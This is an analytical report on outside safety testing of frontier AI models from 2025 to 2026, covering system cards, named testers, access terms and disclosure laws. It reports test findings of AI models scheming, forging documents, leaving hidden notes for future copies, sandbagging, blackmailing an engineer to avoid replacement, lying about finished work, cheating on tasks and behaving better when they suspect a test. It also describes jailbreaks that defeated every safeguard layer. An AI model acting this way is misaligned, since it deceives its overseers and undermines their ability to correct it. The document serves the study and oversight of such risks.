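Days before the o3 release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and a current tester called the change "reckless".

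Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure* also reports a former technical employee's complaint that it is bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the released model. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. When Obsolete, a publication on AI, asked about the shorter testing times, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework.

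The comparison with GPT-4 is probably a little unfair. OpenAI finished training that model about seven months before its release, and the six months seem to refer to most of that period, not to one evaluator's access. METR also had o3 for 15 days, about twice as long as it had GPT-4.5. Even so, 15 days include at most 11 working days, fewer than the 20 that one proposal sets for its lowest level of access. Efficient automation does not fully resolve the complaint either, because it speeds up existing tests, whereas METR needed people to read what o3 had done to discover that some of its successes were fake.

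OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints and final release candidates, but its card describes METR's work as covering earlier checkpoints. OpenAI's claim is hard to assess from outside. Whether testing earlier checkpoints mattered depends on what OpenAI changed afterwards. Such changes can be large, as they were in the next major release.

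### Claude Opus 4: advice against a version that never came out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. It had hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, to reduce blind spots in its own assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reproduces Apollo's summary, which is the harshest outside finding in any card covered so far.

Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. When it schemed, it was more proactive than past models, and it sometimes deepened the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some cases it tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could sandbag when it learned that high scores would stop its deployment. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed, and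 that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But because it schemed so often where deception was useful, Apollo advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally."

Anthropic largely accepted the findings, which matched its own observations of the snapshot. It attributed them to the snapshot being far too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up. Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training, and it restored the dataset as one of several fixes. It also pointed out that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that details such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." made the scenarios artificial. Anthropic still called the increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet "highly concerning".

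Apollo did not repeat its tests on the final model. Anthropic believed that the released Opus 4 behaved roughly like other deployed models in such situations, based partly on an automated audit in which an AI agent tried to make the model misbehave in 414 conversations. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* liked the card overall but found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again for the final version. The commenter thought other companies were far worse because they neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable precautions.

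The criticism seems right. Anthropic had a plausible explanation of what had gone wrong and some evidence that it had fixed the problem, but it produced that evidence itself and wanted to release the model. Repeating the same tests would have been the obvious check. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing advice that many companies would have left out, and it also reported unflattering results of its own. In one internal scenario, Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs to avoid being replaced, even when told that its successor shared its values.

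The US and UK institutes also tested Opus 4 for CBRN, cyber and autonomy risks before its release. Anthropic published none of their findings. It promised them a minimally redacted copy of its internal capabilities report, which would let them review the company's reasoning as well as the model.

Outside red teamers in biology contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 protections. Several told the company that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. Anthropic's own tests also showed clear gains on tasks related to acquiring viruses. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for CBRN weapons, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

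### An outside test of the model's welfare

Anthropic also commissioned Eleos AI Research to assess Opus 4's potential welfare, which falls outside the seven domains. Eleos examined whether the model might have experiences or interests that matter morally, and how it might want people to treat it. Eleos interviewed an intermediate snapshot at length, then checked its findings on the final model.

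Opus 4 usually said it did not know whether it was conscious. When asked to rate its welfare, assuming it had any, it gave mostly positive answers. When asked whether it consented to deployment, it often wanted to know more about the effects and the safeguards for users. If the interviewer raised AI welfare, it asked for welfare testing and independent representation first.

The model's answers also changed dramatically with context. Simple changes to the prompt could make it insist that it was a person or dismiss the idea of its welfare. This makes it difficult to treat any one answer as a report of something inside the model. Eleos was unsure how much such interviews reveal, but thought they provided limited evidence and set a useful precedent. The assessment gets no coverage mark because the seven domains all concern harm that a model might do to people.

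### ChatGPT agent: biology experts before launch

In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Before the launch, OpenAI had biology experts probe a helpful-only version, as it later did for GPT-5. The experts marked where the model gave real step-by-step help and where it only summarised.

The experts' judgements became part of the overall deployment assessment, but OpenAI does not attribute any particular product change to them in its November account.

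### Coverage marks for the period

Gemini 2.5 Pro has "After" marks because the public could use it from March, but outsiders tested a version from May. Counting from general availability would change those marks to "Unnamed". The outside tests of prompt injection and of compliance with harmful requests count towards safeguards.

The Claude column covers only Opus 4, because Anthropic does not credit the institutes, Apollo or Eleos with any work on Sonnet 4. Scheming is marked "Named" in that column even though Apollo tested a version that Anthropic never released. For o3 and o4-mini, the red teamers' comparisons of answers to image prompts count towards societal harms.

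The marks for Llama 4 and Grok 4 are based on the Future of Life Institute's summaries of their cards. ChatGPT agent has no column because OpenAI's account covers only biology, where its mark would be "Unnamed". A dash again means the developer credits no outsider with work in that domain.

No outside tester is credited with testing persuasion in any of these models. OpenAI had measured it for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, but the version of its Preparedness Framework introduced with o3 tracks only biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

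| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | Llama 4 (April) | o3 and o4-mini (April) | Claude Opus 4 (May) | Grok 4 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | After (unnamed) | Developer | Named | Named | Developer |
| Cyber | After (unnamed) | Developer | Named | Named | Developer |
| Autonomy | Developer | Not reported | Named | Named | Not reported |
| Scheming | After (unnamed) | Not reported | Named | Named | Developer |
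| Safeguards | After (unnamed) | – | Named | Developer | – |
| Persuasion | – | – | – | Developer | Developer |
| Societal and user harms | After (unnamed) | – | Unnamed | Developer | – |

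## August to December 2025: The widest outside coverage, unevenly spread

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) was the first to name outside testers in all seven risk domains. It lists nine outside organisations, compared with five in the o3 card, and reports more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers and experts.

GPT-5 is a group of models. The fast model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, and the slower gpt-5-thinking reasons before it answers. Both have smaller versions. Every external testing result that the card attributes to a specific model is for gpt-5-thinking.

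That choice makes sense for weapons and hacking, where the strongest model usually matters most, but it left the card with no outside results for gpt-5-thinking-mini or gpt-5-main. In OpenAI's own tests on a cyber range, gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking, though OpenAI judged that neither posed a high cyber risk. OpenAI also found that gpt-5-main was worse than GPT-4o at handling some hateful and sexual requests.

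| Tester | Domain | Access | Separate report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Ordinary and helpful-only versions | None cited |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber | 50 turns per challenge | Yes |
| METR | Autonomy | Three weeks, with some reasoning traces and background information | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Scheming | Limited access to reasoning traces, and a helpful-only version | None cited |
| Gray Swan | Safeguards | Its own online arena | None cited |
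| FAR.AI | Safeguards | 80 hours over one week | None cited |
| CAISI (US) | Cyber, biology, chemistry, safeguards | Early access | None cited |
| UK AISI | Cyber, biology, chemistry, safeguards | Early access, prototype safeguards and details of how they work | None cited |
| Microsoft AI Red Team | 18 kinds of harm | Several weeks with successive versions | None cited |

The last column is based on OpenAI's November account of its outside testing, which cites separate GPT-5 reports by METR and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs).

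### What the capability testers found

SecureBio found GPT-5 about as capable in biology as o3. On its virology test, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% and o3 42.0%, while human experts scored 22.6% on questions matched to their specialities. SecureBio also set longer tasks, such as designing DNA fragments. The ordinary version of GPT-5 refused every prompt. The helpful-only version did much better than experienced people overall, but was below the human level at automating a laboratory procedure with a robot.

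The helpful-only version scored lower than the ordinary one on some question sets, including one about human pathogens, where it scored 42.9% against 53.7%. The two versions were about two weeks apart in development, which may explain part of the gap. Still, testers cannot assume that a model without refusals will show the system's full capability.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists six sets of biology tests for GPT-5, of which only SecureBio's was external. OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met this threshold, but applied the stricter protections as a precaution.

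Pattern Labs tested GPT-5 on 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Its total was 25, compared with 23 for o3 in April.

GPT-5 solved a four-machine challenge that o3 had failed. After a direct attack on the target failed, it searched an unprotected file server and found the target's activity logs, its connection settings and the key to a digital certificate. It used these to forge a certificate, set up a fake server, and change the settings so that the target connected to the fake server and sent it the secret file. Pattern Labs still concluded that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, because it could not solve the hard challenges.

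METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes at a 50% success rate, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to:

- speed up AI researchers more than tenfold
- mislead researchers about its abilities in a significant, strategic way, or sabotage AI development
- copy itself and survive outside human control

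It expected these conclusions to hold for some further development, up to another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

METR used an AI monitor to check 789 GPT-5 test runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. People who read some of the reasoning traces found that the model sometimes considered that it might be in a test and changed its approach accordingly. It once correctly named the METR task it was working on.

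Because test scores alone cannot rule out sandbagging, METR also asked OpenAI a list of questions. OpenAI answered, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the evaluation as a big step forward, partly because of these answers. The answers are useful because only OpenAI knows how it trained the model, but they also make METR's conclusion depend on OpenAI having answered truthfully.

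METR also noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can speed up research or be stolen before its public release. The Future of Life Institute records that outside testing of GPT-5 finished after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company.

Apollo Research ran 26 evaluations, with more than 4,600 samples, designed to elicit deception. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of samples and o3 in 8%. The helpful-only version of GPT-5 did so in 28%, which suggests safety training accounted for much of GPT-5's low rate. In one scenario, the model was under pressure to falsify a log. It acted covertly 3.4% of the time when given an ordinary goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service, and 20.7% of the time when the prompt made the goal its only measure of success.

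GPT-5 often reasoned about what a "typical eval" looks like or what the grader wanted, and it did so less in the samples where it acted covertly. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the concern that GPT-5 behaved better when it identified a task as a possible test. Apollo said this made it harder to distinguish honest behavior from behavior aimed at passing the test.

### How attackers fared against GPT-5's safeguards

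OpenAI used several layers of protection against biological misuse of GPT-5. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or answer them only in general terms. One automatic filter picked out conversations about biology, and a second, slower one checked the answers and blocked dangerous ones. OpenAI could also ban users who kept making dangerous requests.

Players in Gray Swan's arena made 28,367 attempts to get weapons-related information and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1%. The second filter would have blocked 58 of the 60 examples OpenAI examined, and the other two were grading mistakes. OpenAI also hired 19 biologists, who spent about 380 hours on the task and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Only three of the jailbreaks produced specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for a weapon, and the filter would have blocked all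 three.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, found several partial weaknesses and one possible way past the monitoring, though using it made the model's answers much worse. It did not find a complete attack that still produced good answers.

UK AISI did find a jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards. It had access to prototype safeguards, OpenAI's rules on biological content, the monitoring system's design and the filters' reasoning. The result supports the case for deeper access, though it does not prove that access made the difference, since the teams also differed in skill and time. OpenAI was still fixing the vulnerability when it published the card. It said that anyone developing the attack in practice would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban.

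CAISI tested the safeguards too, but the card includes no findings from that testing. It also doesn't include either institute's results on what GPT-5 could do in cyber, biology or chemistry.

### Does Microsoft count as an outsider?

The Microsoft AI Red Team had the widest scope of the nine. More than 70 security and safety experts tested GPT-5 by hand, and automated tools ran almost a million hostile conversations. The team covered weapons, hacking, autonomy, deception, persuasion, violent and sexual content, child safety, misinformation, privacy and harassment. It also tested for "psychosocial" harms, such as emotional dependence on the chatbot and poor answers to people in crisis.

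Microsoft judged GPT-5 as safe as o3 or safer in most of the critical categories. Simple jailbreaks rarely worked, but longer, tailored attacks occasionally did. Microsoft also found that GPT-5 had room to improve at noticing and responding when someone seemed to be in mental or emotional distress, which matched OpenAI's own results for earlier models. The card gives no failure rates for the 18 areas.

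Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sells products built on its models, so it had a financial interest in the release. It also had a reason to look for faults, because unsafe answers in its own products would harm its customers and its reputation. Money alone doesn't disqualify a tester, since OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in cash or by covering the cost of using the model. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results, and some assessors decline it. But unlike an investor, an ordinary contractor doesn't gain from the model's commercial success.

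Microsoft counts as an external tester here because it is a separate company with its own staff and methods. But it is not independent in the way METR is, since METR takes no payment for its assessments. No other named tester covered persuasion or user harms, so excluding Microsoft would lower GPT-5's mark for persuasion to "Developer" and its mark for societal and user harms to "Unnamed".

The unnamed testers in that second domain included 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, policing and security. They tried to plan violent attacks with GPT-5 and o3 side by side, without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5 the safer model about 65% of the time.

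### gpt-oss: reviewing a worst case

Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. It asked outsiders to review its worst-case retraining study for these models rather than repeat it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the study, focuses on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI first trained it to comply with unsafe requests. It then trained one version on biology, with web browsing and data from experts, and another on hacking challenges. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that neither version reached "High" capability.

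METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They received an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. They did not see results for gpt-oss, the model OpenAI planned to release, because OpenAI had not yet applied the method to it. According to METR (2025), the draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which the company had given the same kind of training.

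OpenAI also restricted what outside reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, improve either the tests or the attempt to draw out dangerous abilities, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. o3 had already beaten the expert level on the other three biology tests, so a flaw in ProtocolQA could have changed whether a model counted as High.

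In response, OpenAI:

- added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures
- created a similar test from procedures that are not available online, so that a model could not have seen the answers
- updated an old virology test
- reported refusals separately from failures of ability
- stated its assumptions about an attacker's money, skill and data

It explained why it had declined three urgent recommendations:

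| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| Let the model make several attempts and keep the best, in all tests | It had done this in part and expected little gain from repeating everything |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | It measured something the other tests missed |
| Estimate how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give | Closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little |

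These are reasonable answers, although the first is a judgement about expected results that outsiders could not check. METR and OpenAI disagreed more seriously about what counts as High. METR had asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it made a "holistic" decision, and later that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. METR considers this request only partially addressed. It counts eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI counts nine.

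The review improved the tests, but the reviewers could not confirm that gpt-oss was below a threshold they had not seen. In its account, METR neither endorses nor disputes the conclusion that the model was below it.

SecureBio, an outside tester, ran its own tests on the biology version, using question sets, longer design tasks and manual red teaming. The biology version generally did better than DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open model that had not had the same extra training, but was less reliable and thorough than o3. OpenAI then compared the biology version with two newer Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could already do in dangerous biology. For cyber, outsiders only reviewed the method.

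### Who approves what testers publish

METR's account of the gpt-oss review also shows how OpenAI's contracts work in practice. Its discussion of the missing criteria originally compared the published paper with the earlier draft. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so and disclosed the change, which it said did not affect its conclusions.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 let testers use their work for research and non-commercial publication, but testers must first submit it to OpenAI and get written approval. The terms of the agreement are confidential. Under one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

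Under the contract, a model version is "non-public" if it is not public on the day the tester wants to publish. A tester can therefore repeat an experiment on the released GPT-5 and publish the result without OpenAI's prior approval, as the Future of Life Institute confirms. Access to helpful-only versions and early snapshots is the most revealing, but these versions normally never become public, so the developer has the most control over results from them. Apollo's 28% deception rate came from such a version, so Apollo would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish it.

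In its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model for programming, METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not try to approve the conclusions. METR said it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

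OpenAI also has the final say on its system cards, though it first lets testers check its summaries of their findings for accuracy. It has not removed everything unfavourable, since the GPT-5 card includes a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. The findings in the card are probably accurate, but testers may have had worse ones that it omits. Separate reports help because testers choose what to emphasise and can disclose what they had to cut.

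External testers can have little time even when the developer cooperates, as the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. METR received the first version of the model on November 4. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the final version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later and published the final report on November 19.

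METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Disallowing 14 successes in which the model had cheated lowered the estimate by about an hour. METR also made a deliberately pessimistic projection that OpenAI's models could reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought even that would be too short for a model to automate most AI research or survive on its own.

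The report does not cover weapons, other misuse, persuasion, wider social effects or the model's alignment. METR had assessed general sabotage of the developer's work for GPT-5, but left it out here because a convincing assessment might require much closer cooperation with OpenAI. It still checked whether the model might have tampered with the evidence.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29. The Future of Life Institute lists only two outside testers for it, UK AISI and Apollo Research, both of which looked for misaligned behaviour. The card mentions many other organisations in its biology and cyber sections, but mostly as suppliers of tests.

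SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop long virology tasks, and SecureBio wrote three further biology tests. For cyber, Anthropic used hacking challenges from Irregular and simulated networks that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University helped build. Anthropic appears to have run all of these itself, so they count as its own tests. It also cites feedback from red teamers on the model's hacking but doesn't say whether they were internal or external.

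Anthropic does not test its models for nuclear and radiological weapons risks itself. It relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which has evaluated its models under a formal partnership since February 2024. To protect secret information, the agency gives Anthropic only general scores and guidance, which Anthropic does not publish. The Sonnet 4.5 system card describes this arrangement but does not say that the agency tested the model before release. Anthropic also ran no specific tests for chemical weapons, and says it relies on partners there too.

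Outside biologists had helped Anthropic decide on stricter ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May. For Sonnet 4.5, the company used neither expert red teamers nor trials with human participants. Its policy did not require a full assessment, because Sonnet 4.5 did not count as "notably more capable" than earlier models. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections again and relied on automated tests to rule out the next level, ASL-4. Forgoing outside experts was sensible for the ASL-3 decision, since those protections were already in place, but it meant that no outside experts checked the decision to rule out ASL-4.

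UK AISI received an early version on September 22, a week before the release, and had to send Anthropic its findings in time for the card. Apollo also worked on short notice, and both called their findings preliminary.

UK AISI tested how the model acted when it learned that its developer would replace it. The model acted to preserve itself about half as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Claude Opus 4.1. When it did resist, it usually gave reasons other than self-preservation, such as doubts about whether the replacement was legitimate. UK AISI built these tests partly on scenarios and software from Anthropic, so they were not wholly independent of the company's methods.

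Apollo found that the model did not practise strategic deception by default in any of the tasks, while comparison models did so in up to 12% of cases. Unlike the early version of Opus 4, it did not escalate its attempts. But Apollo found some evidence of sandbagging when the model saw hints that high scores would lead its developer to remove its abilities.

Both testers also found that Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. Unprompted remarks about this appeared in 16.6% of UK AISI's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Unambiguous references to being evaluated appeared 58% of the time in Apollo's tests, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low deception rate.

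Anthropic could investigate further because it had access to the model's internal workings. It found patterns of activity that corresponded to the model suspecting a test, and weakened them. The model then behaved worse, but even its worst rates of misaligned behaviour were lower than those of earlier Claude models. This is the best evidence in the card that the improvement was real, but only Anthropic could produce it, since neither outside tester is reported to have had access to the model's internal workings.

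Testing for biological risk widened again with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November. The biological results in its card include a virology trial, red teaming by experts and red teaming with CAISI. All three addressed the ASL-4 level, which Anthropic had ruled out for Sonnet 4.5 using only automated tests.

### Google and the Chinese developers

Google had kept its testers anonymous for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November, it said that UK AISI had received early access, and it named Apollo Research and the companies Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent assessors.

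Three Chinese developers disclosed much less about outside testing. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of it for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Z.ai, which makes GLM-4.6, told the institute that it had worked on "general safety issues" with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under the industry ministry.

Z.ai said that outside testers could use a helpful-only or base model with no limit on queries, and could publish without its approval once the model was released. As described, these terms give testers more freedom than OpenAI's contracts do. Z.ai also referred to external evaluations of situational awareness (what a model understands about its own circumstances), scheming and hacking, completed before it deployed the model widely inside the company. Readers have little to assess, because the institute's summary contains no findings and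 does not link the academy to any of these three subjects.

Outside evaluators filled part of the gap after release. METR lists evaluations from February to June 2025 of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, all done without the companies' involvement. The developers could not veto these reports, but METR concentrates on autonomy, so the reports do not replace outside tests for weapons risks or everyday harms.

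### Coverage marks for the period

A dash again means no credited outside work. For gpt-oss, CBRN is marked "Named" because of SecureBio's tests, and cyber is marked "Review". Sonnet 4.5 is marked "Developer" for CBRN, the cautious choice, because its card does not tie the nuclear agency's work to that model. Anthropic's tests of requests for political influence operations count towards persuasion.

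Among the later models, Claude Opus 4.5 earns "Named" for CBRN through CAISI's red teaming, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max earns it for autonomy through METR's evaluation.

| Domain | gpt-oss (August) | GPT-5 (August) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Named | Named | Developer |
| Cyber | Review | Named | Developer |
| Autonomy | Developer | Named | Developer |
| Scheming | – | Named | Named |
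| Safeguards | – | Named | Developer |
| Persuasion | – | Named (Microsoft only) | Developer |
| Societal and user harms | Developer | Named (Microsoft only) | Developer |

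## 2026: Disclosure laws and the outside tests in the cards that followed

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, no American law required it to report what outside testers had done. California's SB 53 has required large developers to report this since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act adds a nearly identical requirement on January 1, 2027.

### What the rules require

Under both laws, a large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and any other steps taken under its safety framework. A company could comply with the clause on third-party evaluators by reporting that no outsider took part.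 The clause does not require a company to name its testers or to separate their findings from its own.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more, but only of companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary and helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for these models began on August 2, 2025 and became enforceable a year later. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk and to give them adequate access, which can include a model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest protections. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without permission.

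The code lets a signatory do without outside evaluators in two cases: if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it cannot secure qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations do this work. METR did not evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because it lacked capacity.

Illinois's SB 315 contains the same disclosure duty as California's law and adds a yearly audit starting January 1, 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the outcome. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it published under the law. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

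The Illinois auditor has stronger legal backing than any outside tester covered so far, but it checks whether a company has met its obligations under its own safety framework and does not have to test a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three of these frameworks, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to use outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises to use them "when available and feasible". A company with such a framework could probably pass its audit in a year when no outsider had tested its models.

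None of the three state laws lists domains that outsiders must test. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The EU code comes closest to setting the domains, because it requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control covers parts of both autonomy and scheming. Neither California's definition nor the EU code's four risks include biased output or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

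### Four flagship models compared

The cards for four leading models from the first half of 2026 differ widely in what they disclose. The table combines the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 summary with the companies' answers to its survey.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named outsiders | UK AISI | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI, Handshake AI, and four biosecurity advisers |
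| Deepest access reported | Unreleased version with its chain of thought | Helpful-only or base model | Safety filters off | Helpful-only or base model |
| Longest continuous access | Not given | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not given |
| Tests finished before wide use inside the company | Not given | No | Not given | Yes |

The longest reported access period was again shorter than the 20 working days proposed for even the lowest access level. None of the four companies reported giving outsiders access to a model's internal activations.

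Anthropic named fewer outside testers for Claude Opus 4.7 than it had for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. In 2025 the US and UK institutes tested Opus 4 for CBRN, cyber and autonomy risks, and Apollo tested it for scheming. In February 2026 the alignment part of the Opus 4.6 card still listed three outside testers: UK AISI, Apollo and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses. For Opus 4.7, the Future of Life Institute lists only UK AISI, which tested the model's hacking ability and audited its behaviour for signs of misalignment.

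Opus 4.7 may have had wider coverage than that. In an unofficial Chinese translation of its card, Anthropic thanks several external testers and lists the EU code's four risks as the areas assessed: cyber, loss of control, CBRN and harmful manipulation. If the translation is accurate, outsiders also examined CBRN and manipulation, but the passage does not identify those testers or give their findings. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts also red teamed the model. They found it good at combining published research and weak at work that needed new approaches. It is unclear whether any of them came from outside Anthropic.

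### GPT-5.5: more published findings, but no test by METR

The GPT-5 card had left out what the two government institutes learned about the model's capabilities. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published short accounts of both institutes' results.

CAISI and other parts of the US government tested whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. CAISI found no broad increase in dangerous capability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. From April 2 to 9, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off. The later version beat every human expert score on fixed question sets, but frequent refusals made one of the longer tests hard to interpret. SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak the model. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

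The cyber results had changed more since 2025. Irregular had concluded that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. It found that GPT-5.5 gave significant help to novices and moderately skilled attackers, and could assist highly skilled ones. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of Irregular's 11 long scenarios, with an average success rate of 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4.

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, so UK AISI limited its conclusion to small, poorly protected networks that an attacker has already entered. The model failed on a simulated industrial control system.

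UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop the jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI reports that they used Codex, its programming agent, to build software that carried the attack from one exchange to the next. OpenAI then changed the safeguards but misconfigured the version it sent to UK AISI, so the institute could not check whether the final protections worked, and no retest by its team has been published. Other external red teamers helped test later versions, and OpenAI reports that the final one blocked every serious jailbreak they had confirmed.

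Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for scheming and sabotage. In one test, Apollo gave the model an impossible programming task, and the model lied about finishing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The model took no deceptive actions on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour. It voiced a moderate or stronger suspicion that it was in an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for pre-release GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for pre-release GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe from scheming than earlier models did.

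Two kinds of outside coverage disappeared between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because it was short of capacity and had begun a longer collaboration with OpenAI on automated AI research and loss of control. The GPT-5.5 card's section on AI self-improvement contains only OpenAI's own tests. Microsoft, the only named outsider to test GPT-5 for persuasion and user harms, is not among the testers OpenAI listed for GPT-5.5.

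OpenAI's survey answers also describe broader outside testing than its card does. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that UK AISI and CAISI had both evaluated cyber, biological and chemical capabilities as well as safeguards. In the card, UK AISI's work covers cyber and OpenAI's safeguards, and CAISI's covers cyber and biology. The survey answers also name Gray Swan and FAR.AI, while the card's section on cyber red teaming mentions only "external" campaigns.

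### Google and Meta name their testers

Google did not name its outside testers until it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it named Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis in its survey answer and said outside testing had covered CBRN, cyber, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It did not say which tester covered which domain. Apollo specialises in scheming, which suggests it tested for loss of control, but Google has not confirmed this.

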